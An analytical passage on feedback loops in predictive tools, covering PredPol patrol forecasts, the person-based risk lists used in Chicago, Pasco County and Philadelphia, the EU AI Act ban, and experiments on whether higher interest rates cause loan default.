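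As a check, Jabri trained a neural network to imitate PredPol's scores and compared boxes just above the cutoff with boxes just below it. This gave a larger reduction, about 5 crimes per 1,000 boxes. However, the network misclassified about 8% of boxes, which she had to discard, and the stated margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the imitation. Because the jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars, both methods estimate the effect of telling officers to visit a box, and neither shows how often they went.

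Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000 boxes from an average of 1.7, though this was only marginally significant. Police find most traffic offences themselves, so the increase looks like the result of more detection. Calls about shots fired rose by about 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, a statistically significant increase. Jabri suggests that officers in the area heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to report shots with police nearby.

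The boxes also widened racial disparities in some arrests. In a box and its surroundings, arrests of white people for serious violent crime were 68% lower than Jabri would have expected without the patrols, while arrests of Black people were 24% higher. The increase for Black people alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.019). In the boxes alone, the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.085). Traffic arrests in the boxes also increased disproportionately for Black people, but arrests for property crime showed no significant disparity.

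Jabri considers this consistent with officers enforcing the law more unequally inside a box. Patrols could also have deterred white offenders more than Black ones, and arrest counts can't distinguish the two explanations. Her result does not contradict the Los Angeles trial, which compared days when an algorithm chose where to patrol with days when an analyst did. Patrols could have widened the disparity in arrests equally on both.

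### How the loop depends on the crimes in the data

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which incidents the software learns from. If it learns from burglaries, a patrol that deters burglars lowers the box's later score, and the box tends to drop off the list. If it learns from calls about shots fired, the patrol raises the number of calls and helps keep the box on the list.

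The jurisdiction's software used both crime records and calls. By Jabri's estimates, sending 1,000 boxes to officers reduced recorded serious crimes by about 2.9 and increased calls by about 0.6. If the software weighted every incident equally, these changes would together lower the scores of patrolled boxes, the opposite of the runaway loop. This calculation is rough because the 2.9 includes burglaries of homes and businesses, which the software did not use for the old boxes. Traffic incidents would have raised the scores, but the software did not use them.

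Fitzpatrick and colleagues focused on serious violent crime for a similar reason, since reports of it depend less on patrols than reports of most other crimes do.

The records can also change because officers write them differently. Isaac suspected that a department under pressure to show results might manipulate its crime figures once it had the software, and he looked for signs of this in Los Angeles. The last digits of large, genuine counts should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. He measured how far the last digits of property crime counts were from an even spread in each of 59 months, then ran a regression to see whether the gap grew when the department began using PredPol.

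The departure from evenly spread last digits grew in all three divisions during the trial, but the increases were well within the range of chance. It continued to grow in North Hollywood after the trial. Isaac describes that trend as significant at the 5% level, though his regression table marks it only at 10%. The test is also poorly suited to these data, because small counts don't have evenly spread last digits even when everyone records honestly. His dataset averages about 15 crimes of all types a month in each of the city's 1,135 reporting areas, and only some of those are property crimes. The regression is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that PredPol encouraged manipulation.

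### The predictions PredPol sent out

The Markup obtained a much larger set of real predictions, which PredPol had left on an unsecured server. After removing unreliable files, its reporters analysed more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to early 2021. In 32 of the 38, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, those neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of households earning less than $45,000 a year.

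The pattern was widespread but not very strong within each place. The median correlation between a neighbourhood's number of predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and for its white population it was −0.26. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that people in heavily targeted areas had reported more crimes. That may be true, but more reports don't necessarily mean more crime, since the survey in Bogotá showed that reporting rates can differ greatly between districts.

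Some departments also gave the software data on the kinds of incident most likely to start a loop. PredPol told clients to leave out offences without a clear victim, yet it made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey, and many others for drunk driving and traffic incidents. MacDonald said that agencies decide how to use the product. Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime was therefore more realistic than the company's defence implied, although the Piscataway predictions alone aren't enough to show that a loop developed.

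The Markup compared predictions with arrest records from 11 departments to look for effects on policing. Arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Neighbourhoods with many predictions had more arrests per head, but they may already have had more before the software arrived.

The effect may be missing because officers often ignored the boxes. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations, though they occasionally stayed for more than an hour. Officers who ignore a box can't deter crime there or discover more of it. The Markup asked other departments for similar records, but nearly all refused.

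Over 614 days, PredPol predicted 3,276 assaults at the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, more than five a day. Police made 31 arrests there, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company blamed the department for setting up too many shifts, which produced repeated predictions. Many assaults also never lead to an arrest, so these figures can't give the software's error rate.

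### Predictive policing in 2026

By the end of January 2021, 20 of the 38 jurisdictions had stopped using PredPol, according to dates that The Markup confirmed with departments or from contracts and press reports. Los Angeles stopped in April 2020. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021.

The method outlasted those contracts. In July 2026, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an assessment that still treats forecasting as an option for police departments. Jillian Snider, who wrote it, sees the most transparent place-based forecasts as an extension of ordinary hot-spot policing, which has strong evidence behind it. She describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed and wants agencies to confirm that their tools work.

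Government use has also spread to financial data. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media investigation into secretive Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass tips to local police, who then pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime.

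## People labelled likely to offend in Chicago, Pasco County and Philadelphia

A patrol forecast labels a place and directs officers' attention to whoever is there. Police and probation departments have also labelled individuals, whose homes, relatives and workplaces officers can then visit. Police in Chicago listed people at risk of gun violence, the sheriff in Pasco County, Florida, listed "prolific offenders", and Philadelphia's probation department used a machine-learning model to flag people as likely to commit serious crimes. Philadelphia was the only one of the three places where researchers randomly assigned how officers would treat the people labelled high risk.

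### How Chicago chose its list

On 26 March 2013, the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes how the Illinois Institute of Technology scored people for the list. The first version counted only links to homicide victims. If police arrested Adam and Ben together and someone later killed Ben, Adam had a first-degree link. If police had also once arrested Carl with Adam, Carl had a second-degree link. The model added up each person's links over the past five years, giving recent ones more weight, and the estimated risk rose more and more steeply as links increased. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times the general public's, probably more because of the fitted curve than because of real danger, so the institute capped the score at "500+".

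The score estimated only a person's chance of being killed, but the police treated everyone on the list as a person of interest.

District commanders received the names without specific instructions. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at the department's crime-strategy meetings. The list didn't come up in more than two thirds of the presentations. In 7 districts, officers went to find the people on it, usually at home. In 10, officers made contact if they came across them, and the other 5 did some of both. Senior officers' advice included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, since those arrested for minor offences were soon released. Only one district had a formal programme of visits, which the commander made with someone from a non-profit that arranged services.

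### Shootings and arrests among the people on the list

The police refused to randomise, but they hadn't followed the scores strictly. Some districts with few high scorers listed people with lower scores, and headquarters left some high scorers off the list. Saunders and colleagues could therefore look for unlisted people who resembled the listed ones. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those whose scores, ages and arrest histories were similar to those of the listed people.

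| Event in the following year | Listed people compared with similar unlisted people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times as likely | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 times | 0.96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 0.01 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times | 0.33 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 times | 0.18 |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 times | 0.007 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people got shot, but the estimate's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.7, so a large effect in either direction is possible. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced. Saunders and colleagues attributed the drop to an existing trend because they found even larger falls when they tested hypothetical start dates up to six months earlier.

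Arrests for shootings did rise, although the finding rests on 9 listed people and 5 in the matched group. The department told Saunders and colleagues that this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The extra contact on the street accounted for almost none of the increase, which fits that explanation. If the suspects were guilty, this was a detection effect, and the list helped the police solve more shootings. But the study counted arrests, not convictions, so some of the extra arrests could have been of innocent people who came to mind because of the list.

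The list might also have provoked shootings. Saunders and colleagues tried to check whether the shootings happened before or after the list came out, but they had shooting dates for only 5 of the 9 arrests. Four of those shootings came afterwards, as did 60 of the 68 with known dates in the wider comparison group. They thought it unlikely that the list had provoked shootings, partly because listed people were no more likely to be victims, but they couldn't rule it out. Alternatively, headquarters may have used intelligence to list the more dangerous people among those with similar scores, in which case the list need not have caused any of the difference.

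Three of the 426 people on this first list (0.7%) died by homicide within the year, which was 233 times the rate for the average Chicago resident. But the city had 405 homicides that year, and more than 99% of the victims were not on the list. Even perfect protection for everyone on it could hardly have changed the city's murder rate.

### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel, who was on the list, maintains that it got him shot. He was 22 when a police commander visited his home in the Austin neighbourhood in the summer of 2013. He had several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. According to an August 2013 news report, *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence*, the commander told him that she knew his best friend had been killed the year before, and that the same could happen to him if he didn't change his ways.

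McDaniel described the consequences in The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021). Neighbours had seen the police arrive and leave without arresting him, and some concluded that he was an informant. Officers began hanging around the shop where he worked, and charged him with possession after finding a little marijuana in its safe. He gave interviews and appeared in a documentary to clear his name, but the film crew's presence renewed the suspicion. Some time later, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. In August 2020, two people ambushed him in an alley and shot him again. He says both attacks happened because people thought he was an informant.

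The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, but a surveillance camera recorded the second. Nobody has independently established the attackers' motives. McDaniel lived in a district with almost a tenth of the city's murders, and he had lost a close friend to violence before the police visited him, so he might have been shot anyway. The publicity may have harmed him as much as the original visit did.

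McDaniel's account is still plausible, and the statistical study doesn't contradict it. The study followed people for only a year, and fewer than 5% of those on the list were in the district with formal visits, so it could easily have missed harm that was serious but rare. If McDaniel is right, the prediction fulfilled itself because his neighbours misread a police visit and acted on their mistake, without any change in his own behaviour or his view of himself.

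McDaniel and Shaquon Thomas, a young rapper with a score above 500, would count the same in a tally of successful predictions. Thomas had been wounded in one shooting by the age of 18 and died in another at 19, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*.

### From 426 names to almost 400,000 scores

The department kept changing the model. By July 2018 the department had scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. They used age, past victimisation, and arrests for violence and weapons, and one version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation. Everyone arrested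 in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour, but gunshot victims with no arrests did not.

A warning that someone might be killed could now help send that person to prison. District commanders could use the score when choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. People who had received an official warning visit could face harsher charges if they were later arrested, even if they had no previous convictions.

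These practices could have created a feedback loop, because an arrest for violence or a weapon that was prompted by the score would raise the next score. The department interrupted any such loop by failing to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The inspector general criticised the outdated scores as unreliable. Many officers misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. Chicago shut the programme down in November 2019.

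### Pasco County's prolific offenders

The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, intended from the start to pursue the people his office labelled. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation published in September 2020, describes how the office chose them. People got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores also rose if they missed court dates, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer used the scores to produce a pool of candidates, from which analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders". Analysts and senior officers picked other targets by criteria that the office's manual did not explain.

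Deputies then visited these people at home repeatedly. They made more than 12,500 checks between September 2015 and the Times investigation, or about 13 for each of the 946 targets the office named. Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose one arrest was for stealing motorised bicycles from carports, got at least 21 visits in under five months. The reporters identified 95 targets, about a tenth of the total, who were under 18 when the office listed them, and they consider that an undercount.

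A former corporal, who was suing the office, told the Times that deputies looked for violations such as overgrown grass or faded mailbox numbers when families wouldn't cooperate. If someone didn't pay the fine, a court could issue a warrant, and deputies could then arrest them. An arrest added points to a target's score. Deputies also reported what they learned on each visit about the target's friends and relatives. The system could therefore create a feedback loop, though nobody has measured how many people this kept on the list.

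Some of the people harmed had no score. Tammy Heilman's teenage son was a target. A deputy who wanted to ask about a dirt bike followed Heilman's car, pulled her over for not wearing a seat belt and, after a struggle, arrested her. A second arrest two years later led to 76 days in jail and a guilty plea. She is now a convicted felon and told the Times that she couldn't find work. The Texas diversion study suggests that a felony conviction can make it harder to find work.

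The checks' effect on offending is much less clear. The sheriff's office pointed to a fall in burglaries, thefts and car thefts since 2011, but the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby had a similar drop in property crime. Violent crime rose in Pasco and not in the others, but this isn't good evidence that the checks increased offending, because many other things can change in one county. The closest evidence on the teenagers comes from a study done elsewhere, cited in Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021). It found that the more often police stopped boys, the more delinquency the boys reported up to 18 months later. Because the boys reported their own behaviour, the result can't be explained by police detecting more of it, but the boys whom police stopped most may have differed from the rest in other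 ways.

The county's crime figures could also have improved because targets moved away, even if they kept stealing elsewhere. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, quotes an email in which a deputy described the aim as making targets "move away or go to prison". In a performance review, a second deputy boasted of helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses.

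Four residents, including Heilman, filed the lawsuit in March 2021 and settled on 4 December 2024, just before the trial. The sheriff's office agreed to pay $105,000 and never to resume the programme. It also accepted that the checks had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights by exceeding the ordinary licence to knock on a door, interfering with family relationships and depriving them of liberty without due process. According to the agreement, published by the Institute for Justice (2024), the court had not found the written policies themselves unconstitutional. The sheriff told FOX 13 that settling was "strictly a financial decision" (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The case established how deputies had treated these families, but it could not show whether the programme had raised or lowered crime.

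### The Philadelphia trial

Since 2009, Philadelphia's probation department has used a model to score everyone on probation. The model, a random forest, combines the results of many decision trees and uses 48 predictors, including criminal history, demographics and neighbourhood. It classes people as high risk if it predicts that they will commit murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual offence within two years.

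Hyatt and Barnes (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision*, tested the intensive supervision that the department gave men with that label. Between May 2010 and April 2011, a computer randomly assigned 832 men whom the model had newly classed as high risk, 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary supervision. Men under intensive supervision had to report to an office every week and take a drug test every month. Their officers had no more than 50 cases each, were supposed to visit them at home monthly, and had a zero-tolerance policy on broken rules. Neither the men nor their officers knew about the trial.

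The figures for new offences come from Hyatt and Barnes's summary, *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (2015), and the rest from the trial's profile on CrimeSolutions.

| Event within 12 months | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for a new offence | 40.5% | 41.6% | −1.1 |
| Absconding | 27.3% | 16.1% | +11.2 |
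| Hearing for breaking the rules of probation | 29.0% | 12.4% | +16.6 |
| Time in the local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% | +12.3 |

New offences hardly differed, either overall or for violent, property and drug offences separately. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 8 points fewer to 6 points more. The differences in absconding, hearings and jail were all statistically significant.

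Besides randomising, the trial recorded broken probation rules and new charges separately. Probation officers find more broken rules if they hold more meetings and run more tests. New charges depend mainly on the police and on victims who report crimes. If intensive supervision had led the men to commit far more or far less crime, new charges should have changed too.

Frequent appointments can increase recorded violations even if behaviour stays the same. The department counted two missed appointments in a row as possible absconding. Suppose a man misses one appointment in ten, at random. His chance of missing two in a row at least once in a year is about 10% with monthly appointments and about 38% with weekly ones, although he is no less reliable. Some men may also have really fled to escape the stricter regime. Jail also changed the men's lives, even if it began with a missed meeting or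 a failed drug test that an ordinary officer would never have noticed.

In Chicago, the police who had the list also made the arrests for shootings, and headquarters had chosen whom to list. In Pasco, the sheriff's office scored people, visited them and recorded the results, with no comparison group. Researchers cannot cleanly separate a change in offending from a change in how hard officers were looking in either place.

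The Philadelphia design still leaves some uncertainty. Closer supervision might have deterred some crimes while exposing others, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Hyatt and Barnes expected better detection to lead to earlier arrests, but the time to first arrest was almost identical in the two groups. More of the intensively supervised men spent time in jail, where they had less opportunity to commit crimes outside, so equal numbers of charges could mean that they offended slightly more per day of freedom. Because the model had labelled all 832 men as high risk, the trial measured the effect of acting on the label but not the effect of being labelled.

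If the department counted a prediction as correct whenever a high-risk man went to jail, the model would look right for 68% of high-risk men under intensive supervision but only 55% of those under ordinary supervision.

### The police case for lists

The argument for such lists is based on the fact that a small minority of people commit most crimes. Saunders and colleagues cite research in which programmes aimed at the most active offenders reduced crime significantly. Even Chicago's crude first model identified people at far higher risk of being killed than the average resident, and a department that knows who they are could try to help them before they are harmed.

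Focused deterrence is the best-supported way to do this. Police and community members meet people involved in violence, warn them that further violence will bring a swift response, and offer them help to change course. Christopher Mallette, who ran Chicago's violence reduction strategy, called this "the carrot and the stick" in an interview with The Verge that the AI Incident Database reproduces. A review of such programmes found promising community-wide reductions in crime. But police and residents, rather than a model, had chosen the participants, and almost none of the studies tracked what happened to individual participants.

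The lists in Chicago and Pasco were poor tests of that approach. John Hollywood, who co-wrote the Chicago study, blamed the execution more than the idea. Fortune (2016) reported that the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to find suspects. In Pasco, a spokeswoman said in 2022 that the programme tried to connect past offenders with resources, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The Tampa Bay Times found that the help consisted of a palm-sized card with the contact details of 20 organisations. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the sheriff's policies cited, called the programme one of the worst combinations of "junk science and bad policing" he had seen.

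Focused deterrence requires officers to warn people openly, but in a neighbourhood that distrusts the police, a visit can put the person in danger, as McDaniel says happened to him. It can also make the person distrust offers of help. A social worker who came with the police in 2013 offered to help McDaniel find a job. Years later he turned down similar help from Charles Perry, a former prisoner who had been part of the same visit, because he saw the help as part of the system that had put him on the list.

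Philadelphia's intensive supervision relied mostly on the threat of punishment. Hyatt and Barnes suggest using the extra meetings for treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which their trial did not test. A forecast can also justify less supervision. Hyatt and Barnes report that in a companion trial, the department cut low-risk people's appointments to two a year and gave each officer almost 400 cases, with no appreciable effect on crime. According to CrimeSolutions, some earlier studies found that intensive supervision of low-risk people increased reoffending.

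### The European ban and the systems still in use

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Evans and Nance note in *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*. As in EU data protection law, profiling means roughly the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban can cover companies that act for the police, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a police force predicts crime using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

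The word "solely" narrows the EU AI Act's ban considerably. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains that the ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act classes those systems as high-risk instead. The ban also excludes forecasts about places and predictions about companies or administrative offences.

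The ban would probably not have stopped any of the three American systems outright. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, whereas the ban concerns people who might commit crimes. The later versions came closer to what the ban covers because they also predicted offenders, but they relied heavily on arrest records. Pasco's analysts reviewed the computer's candidates by hand, and Philadelphia's model used criminal history alongside demographics. A regulator would have to decide whether an arrest that never led to a conviction is an objective fact about criminal activity, and whether the human reviewers did more than approve the computer's choices.

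By 2025, several US police agencies had stopped using lists of people they considered likely to offend. Los Angeles ended its scoring of supposed violent offenders in 2018, after an inspector general found that half of the 637 people in the database had at most one arrest for violent crime. Chicago and Pasco County later ended their programmes. Police still act on other information about individuals, such as the Border Patrol's financial tips in 2026. Risk scores are more firmly established for people serving sentences than they ever were in policing. CrimeSolutions rates Philadelphia's intensive supervision programme as "Ineffective" and lists it as active.

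## Whether a higher interest rate causes default

Police have to look for many of the crimes they record, but a lender sees every missed payment, whatever the borrower's score. Detection effects therefore hardly arise in lending, and the main question is whether the risk label changes how people repay. Perdomo and colleagues open their 2020 paper with the standard example, in which a high interest rate makes a risky-looking borrower more likely to default. They present it as a simplified illustration, and Fybish and Susnjak call it a classic self-fulfilling prophecy. Economists have tested this by randomising interest rates, and the largest experiment found that higher rates increased default slightly.

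### Risky borrowers and high rates

People who pay high interest rates would default more often even if the rates had no effect, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. A high rate also puts off people who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere or do without the loan, and those people tend to be safer borrowers.

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at a low interest rate. Eighty go to safe borrowers, of whom 5% default, and 20 go to risky borrowers, of whom 30% default, so 10 borrowers default in total. If the lender raises the interest rate and half the safe borrowers leave, 8 of the remaining 60 default. The default rate rises from 10% to about 13%, although no borrower has become more likely to default.

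Gao and colleagues built a lending simulation on the assumption that a higher interest rate changes who borrows but not the chance of default at any given risk score. Under their formulas, the change in borrowers alone can raise the default rate from 50% to about 58%.

A lender that retrains its model would see defaults rise after it raises rates, whether the higher rates or selection caused the increase. The difference matters to the borrower because, if selection caused it, a lower rate would not have prevented any of the defaults, and the risk label was correct.

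Randomising the advertised rate removes the lender's judgement from the comparison, but people still choose whether to accept the offer. To isolate the effect of the rate, a lender has to vary it at random among people who have already agreed to borrow.

### Surprise discounts in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran an experiment with a South African company that made small, unsecured loans, typically for four months at about 200% a year. In 2003 the company mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate, from 3.25% a month up to the client's usual rate, which for most was 11.75%. About 9% of the clients applied, and 4,348 got loans. A computer revealed the actual rate only after a loan officer had approved the loan. In 41% of cases, that rate was lower than the one in the letter.

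Suppose two clients accept an offer of 11% a month, and one of them then gets a surprise cut to 7%. Both were willing to pay 11%, so if clients who get the cut repay better on average, the lower rate is the reason. Clients who get the cut can also be compared with clients who were offered 7% from the start. Both groups pay the same rate but accepted different offers, so a difference in average repayment comes from selection.

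Karlan and Zinman also randomly selected about 47% of clients to be told that they would keep their new rate on further loans for a year if they repaid on time. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with one asterisk for significance at the 10% level and two for the 5% level.

| Measure of default | Average | One point more per month in the contract | One point more per month in the letter | Promise of the same rate on future loans |
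|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.9* |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.6* | +0.2 | −2.8** |
| Accounts in collection | 12% | +0.1 | +0.7 | −2.5** |

The contract rate had little measurable effect on default. The evidence for the rival explanation, that higher rates attract riskier borrowers, was no stronger. Karlan and Zinman add that the rate offered in the letter could have attracted different kinds of borrower whose effects on default cancelled out.

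The study's best-known estimate is that perhaps 13% to 21% of default was due to moral hazard, meaning here that borrowers try less hard to repay when they have less reason to. This estimate comes from the promise about future loans, which didn't change what anyone owed on the current one, so it isn't the share of defaults that high rates cause. A high-risk label might therefore increase default by taking away the prospect of cheaper credit later, even if today's rate makes little difference.

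### The Mexican credit card experiment

Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied a much larger experiment. A Mexican bank offered a credit card to people on low incomes with little or no credit history. By 2010 the card accounted for about 15% of all first formal loans in Mexico. In March 2007 the bank wrote to a sample of existing cardholders who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months. It randomly set their annual interest rate at 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and their minimum monthly payment at 5% or 10% of what they owed. The usual terms were about 55% and 4%.

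The new terms lasted 26 months, and the bank didn't tell customers they were in a study. They all already had the card, so the new rate couldn't affect who took it out.

The main analysis covers 144,000 of the 162,000 cardholders the bank sampled. It excludes a hold-out group of 18,000 whose interest rates the researchers could not see. Castellanos and colleagues first circulated the study as a working paper in 2018. Its April 2025 revision has the same main results as the version the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted that August.

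Of the customers with a 45% rate and a 5% minimum payment, 19% defaulted during the experiment, meaning they paid less than the minimum three months in a row. Cutting the rate to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, so customers charged three times the rate were only about 15% more likely to default. Officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted, on average, that the cut would lower default by 8.6 points within 18 months, but it lowered default by only 1.03 points in that time.

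The interest rate seems to have affected default mainly through the debt customers accumulated. Customers with a lower rate bought more with the card but owed less, because interest built up more slowly on their old debt. Default fell mostly among people who had already used most of their credit limit. The reduction lasted almost three years after the bank restored its normal terms, as one would expect if those customers had left the experiment with less debt. Default on their other loans didn't change.

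The rate cut had no detectable effect on the newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months when the experiment began, although 36% of them defaulted at the higher rate. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that these customers had fewer other ways to borrow and so tried harder to keep the card. Adjusting for age, earnings, card use and several other characteristics did not remove the difference between new and long-standing customers. This result is evidence against the standard example for new borrowers, the group for whom it might seem most worrying because lenders know least about them and are more likely to label them wrongly.

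A lender can also respond to a high-risk label by demanding faster repayment. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment, probably because some customers didn't have the cash. Customers who had faced the higher minimum finished the experiment with less debt, and over the following years their default rate was about 1 percentage point lower, though this difference was only marginally significant. Demanding faster repayment could therefore help make a forecast of default come true at first but reduce default later.

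### Losing a job

Job loss had a far larger effect on default than the interest rate did. Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to social security records and compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with workers who did not. The layoffs weren't random, but default had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. Losing a job raised the chance of default within 18 months by 7.6 percentage points, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period.

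A high interest rate on a small debt may cause less default than unemployment because it costs people less money. Over 18 months, the lower interest rate reduced a customer's required payments by about 2,900 pesos, while losing a job cost about 21,300 pesos, even after allowing for informal work. In both cases, each 1,000 pesos changed the chance of default by about 0.36 percentage points.

### A larger estimate from Uruguay

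Studies that don't assign interest rates at random can produce a much larger estimate of their effect on default. Bertoletti, Borraz and Sanroman, in *Consumer Debt and Poverty*, matched Uruguay's register of consumer loans to the records of people who had applied for social benefits. Borrowers poor enough to qualify for a family benefit defaulted 25.5 percentage points more often than people who weren't in the benefit records. Among customers of the same lender in the same month, the gap was 16.9 points. For people in the deepest poverty, the same comparison reduced the gap from 38.9 points to 26.1. Bertoletti and colleagues conclude that interest rates explain roughly 30% of the first gap and 40% of the second, though both gaps shrank by about a third.

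The register doesn't contain the interest rate on each loan. Bertoletti and colleagues assumed that a lender charges all its customers the same rate in a given month, so that comparing customers of one lender removes any difference in rates. But the comparison also removes every other difference between lenders, including how strictly they screen applicants. By their estimates, banks charged about 56% a year, while lending firms, which make fewer demands on applicants, charged about 130%. Someone who can borrow only from a lending firm may be more likely to default, whatever the interest rate.

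They also added an approximate interest rate directly to the model, which reduced the gap only from 25.5 points to 21.9. When they adjusted for both this rate and features of the borrowers' debts, such as how many lenders each borrower used, the gap was 17.4 points.

The poor borrowers got 62% of their loans from lending firms, compared with 45% for everyone else, so the average interest rates of the two groups differed by 12 or 13 points. If that difference caused the whole 8.6-point reduction in the gap, each point of interest raised the default rate by roughly 0.7 points, eight times the Mexican estimate. Each point could conceivably raise default more at rates of 130% than at the much lower rates in Mexico, but selection is at least as good an explanation.

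### The strength of the feedback loop

In the Mexican experiment, a 30-point difference in interest rates changed default by 2.5 points, or about 0.083 points per point of interest. The strength of the feedback is this figure multiplied by the points of interest the lender adds for each point of predicted risk. If a lender adds one point of interest per point of risk, the strength is 0.083, less than half the 0.2 in the earlier invented example. The South African result is too imprecise to contradict this. Converted to annual rates, its 95% confidence interval for accounts in collection runs from about −0.07 to 0.09 points per point of interest.

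Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at the interest rate the lender charges for a 20% risk, but the lender mistakenly forecasts 30%. If it adds one percentage point to the rate for each point of forecast risk, it charges 10 points too much and 20.8% default. The lender retrains its model, forecasts 20.8%, and lowers the rate, after which 20.1% default. The table shows what would happen with steeper pricing if default kept responding to the rate in the same way.

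| Interest added per point of predicted risk | Feedback strength | Extra interest in the first round | Default rate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.083 | 10 points | 20.8%, 20.1%, 20.0% |
| 3 points | 0.25 | 30 points | 22.5%, 20.6%, 20.2% |
| 6 points | 0.5 | 60 points | 25.0%, 22.5%, 21.3% |
| 12 points | 1 | 120 points | 30.0%, 30.0%, 30.0% |

Retraining corrects the mistake as long as the strength is below 1. In the last row, the false forecast comes completely true, so the lender would never discover its error. But the interest rate would have to rise by 120 points for this to happen, and the experiment covered a range of only 30 points, so the last two rows go far beyond the evidence.

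Even a weak feedback loop has a lasting effect when the difference in risk is real. Suppose one group's default rate would be 10 percentage points higher than another's if both paid the same interest rate. Adding one point of interest per point of risk eventually widens the gap to 10.9 points, and adding three widens it to 13.3. As in the earlier lending example, a calibration check would not reveal the widening.

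Lenders have a reason to raise the interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of default risk. Consider a lender that makes one-year loans, loses the whole loan when someone defaults, and has no other costs. To break even, it must charge 25% interest if 20% of its borrowers default, and 100% if 50% do. Around a 20% risk, each extra point of risk requires about 1.6 points of interest, which gives a feedback strength of 0.13. Around a 50% risk, it requires about 4 points, which gives a strength of 0.33. The strength would reach 1 only at a predicted risk of about 71%, and few lenders would make such a risky loan.

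### Other loans and other borrowers

The Mexican estimate is at the low end of the published range. Economists often express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in default for each 1% change in the interest rate. Castellanos and colleagues calculate an elasticity of 0.20 for their experiment and list four earlier studies with values from 0.01 to 2.2. At the Mexican card's default and interest rates, an elasticity of 2.2 would mean that each extra percentage point of interest raised default by 0.93 percentage points. Even if the lender raised the interest rate by just one point for each extra point of default, the resulting loop would take many rounds to die out.

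A high elasticity matters less where default is rare. One of the four studies, by Karlan and Zinman, found an elasticity of 1.8 at a Mexican microlender where fewer than 1% of borrowers defaulted. At an interest rate of 50%, raising the rate by one percentage point would therefore increase the default rate by less than 0.04 percentage points.

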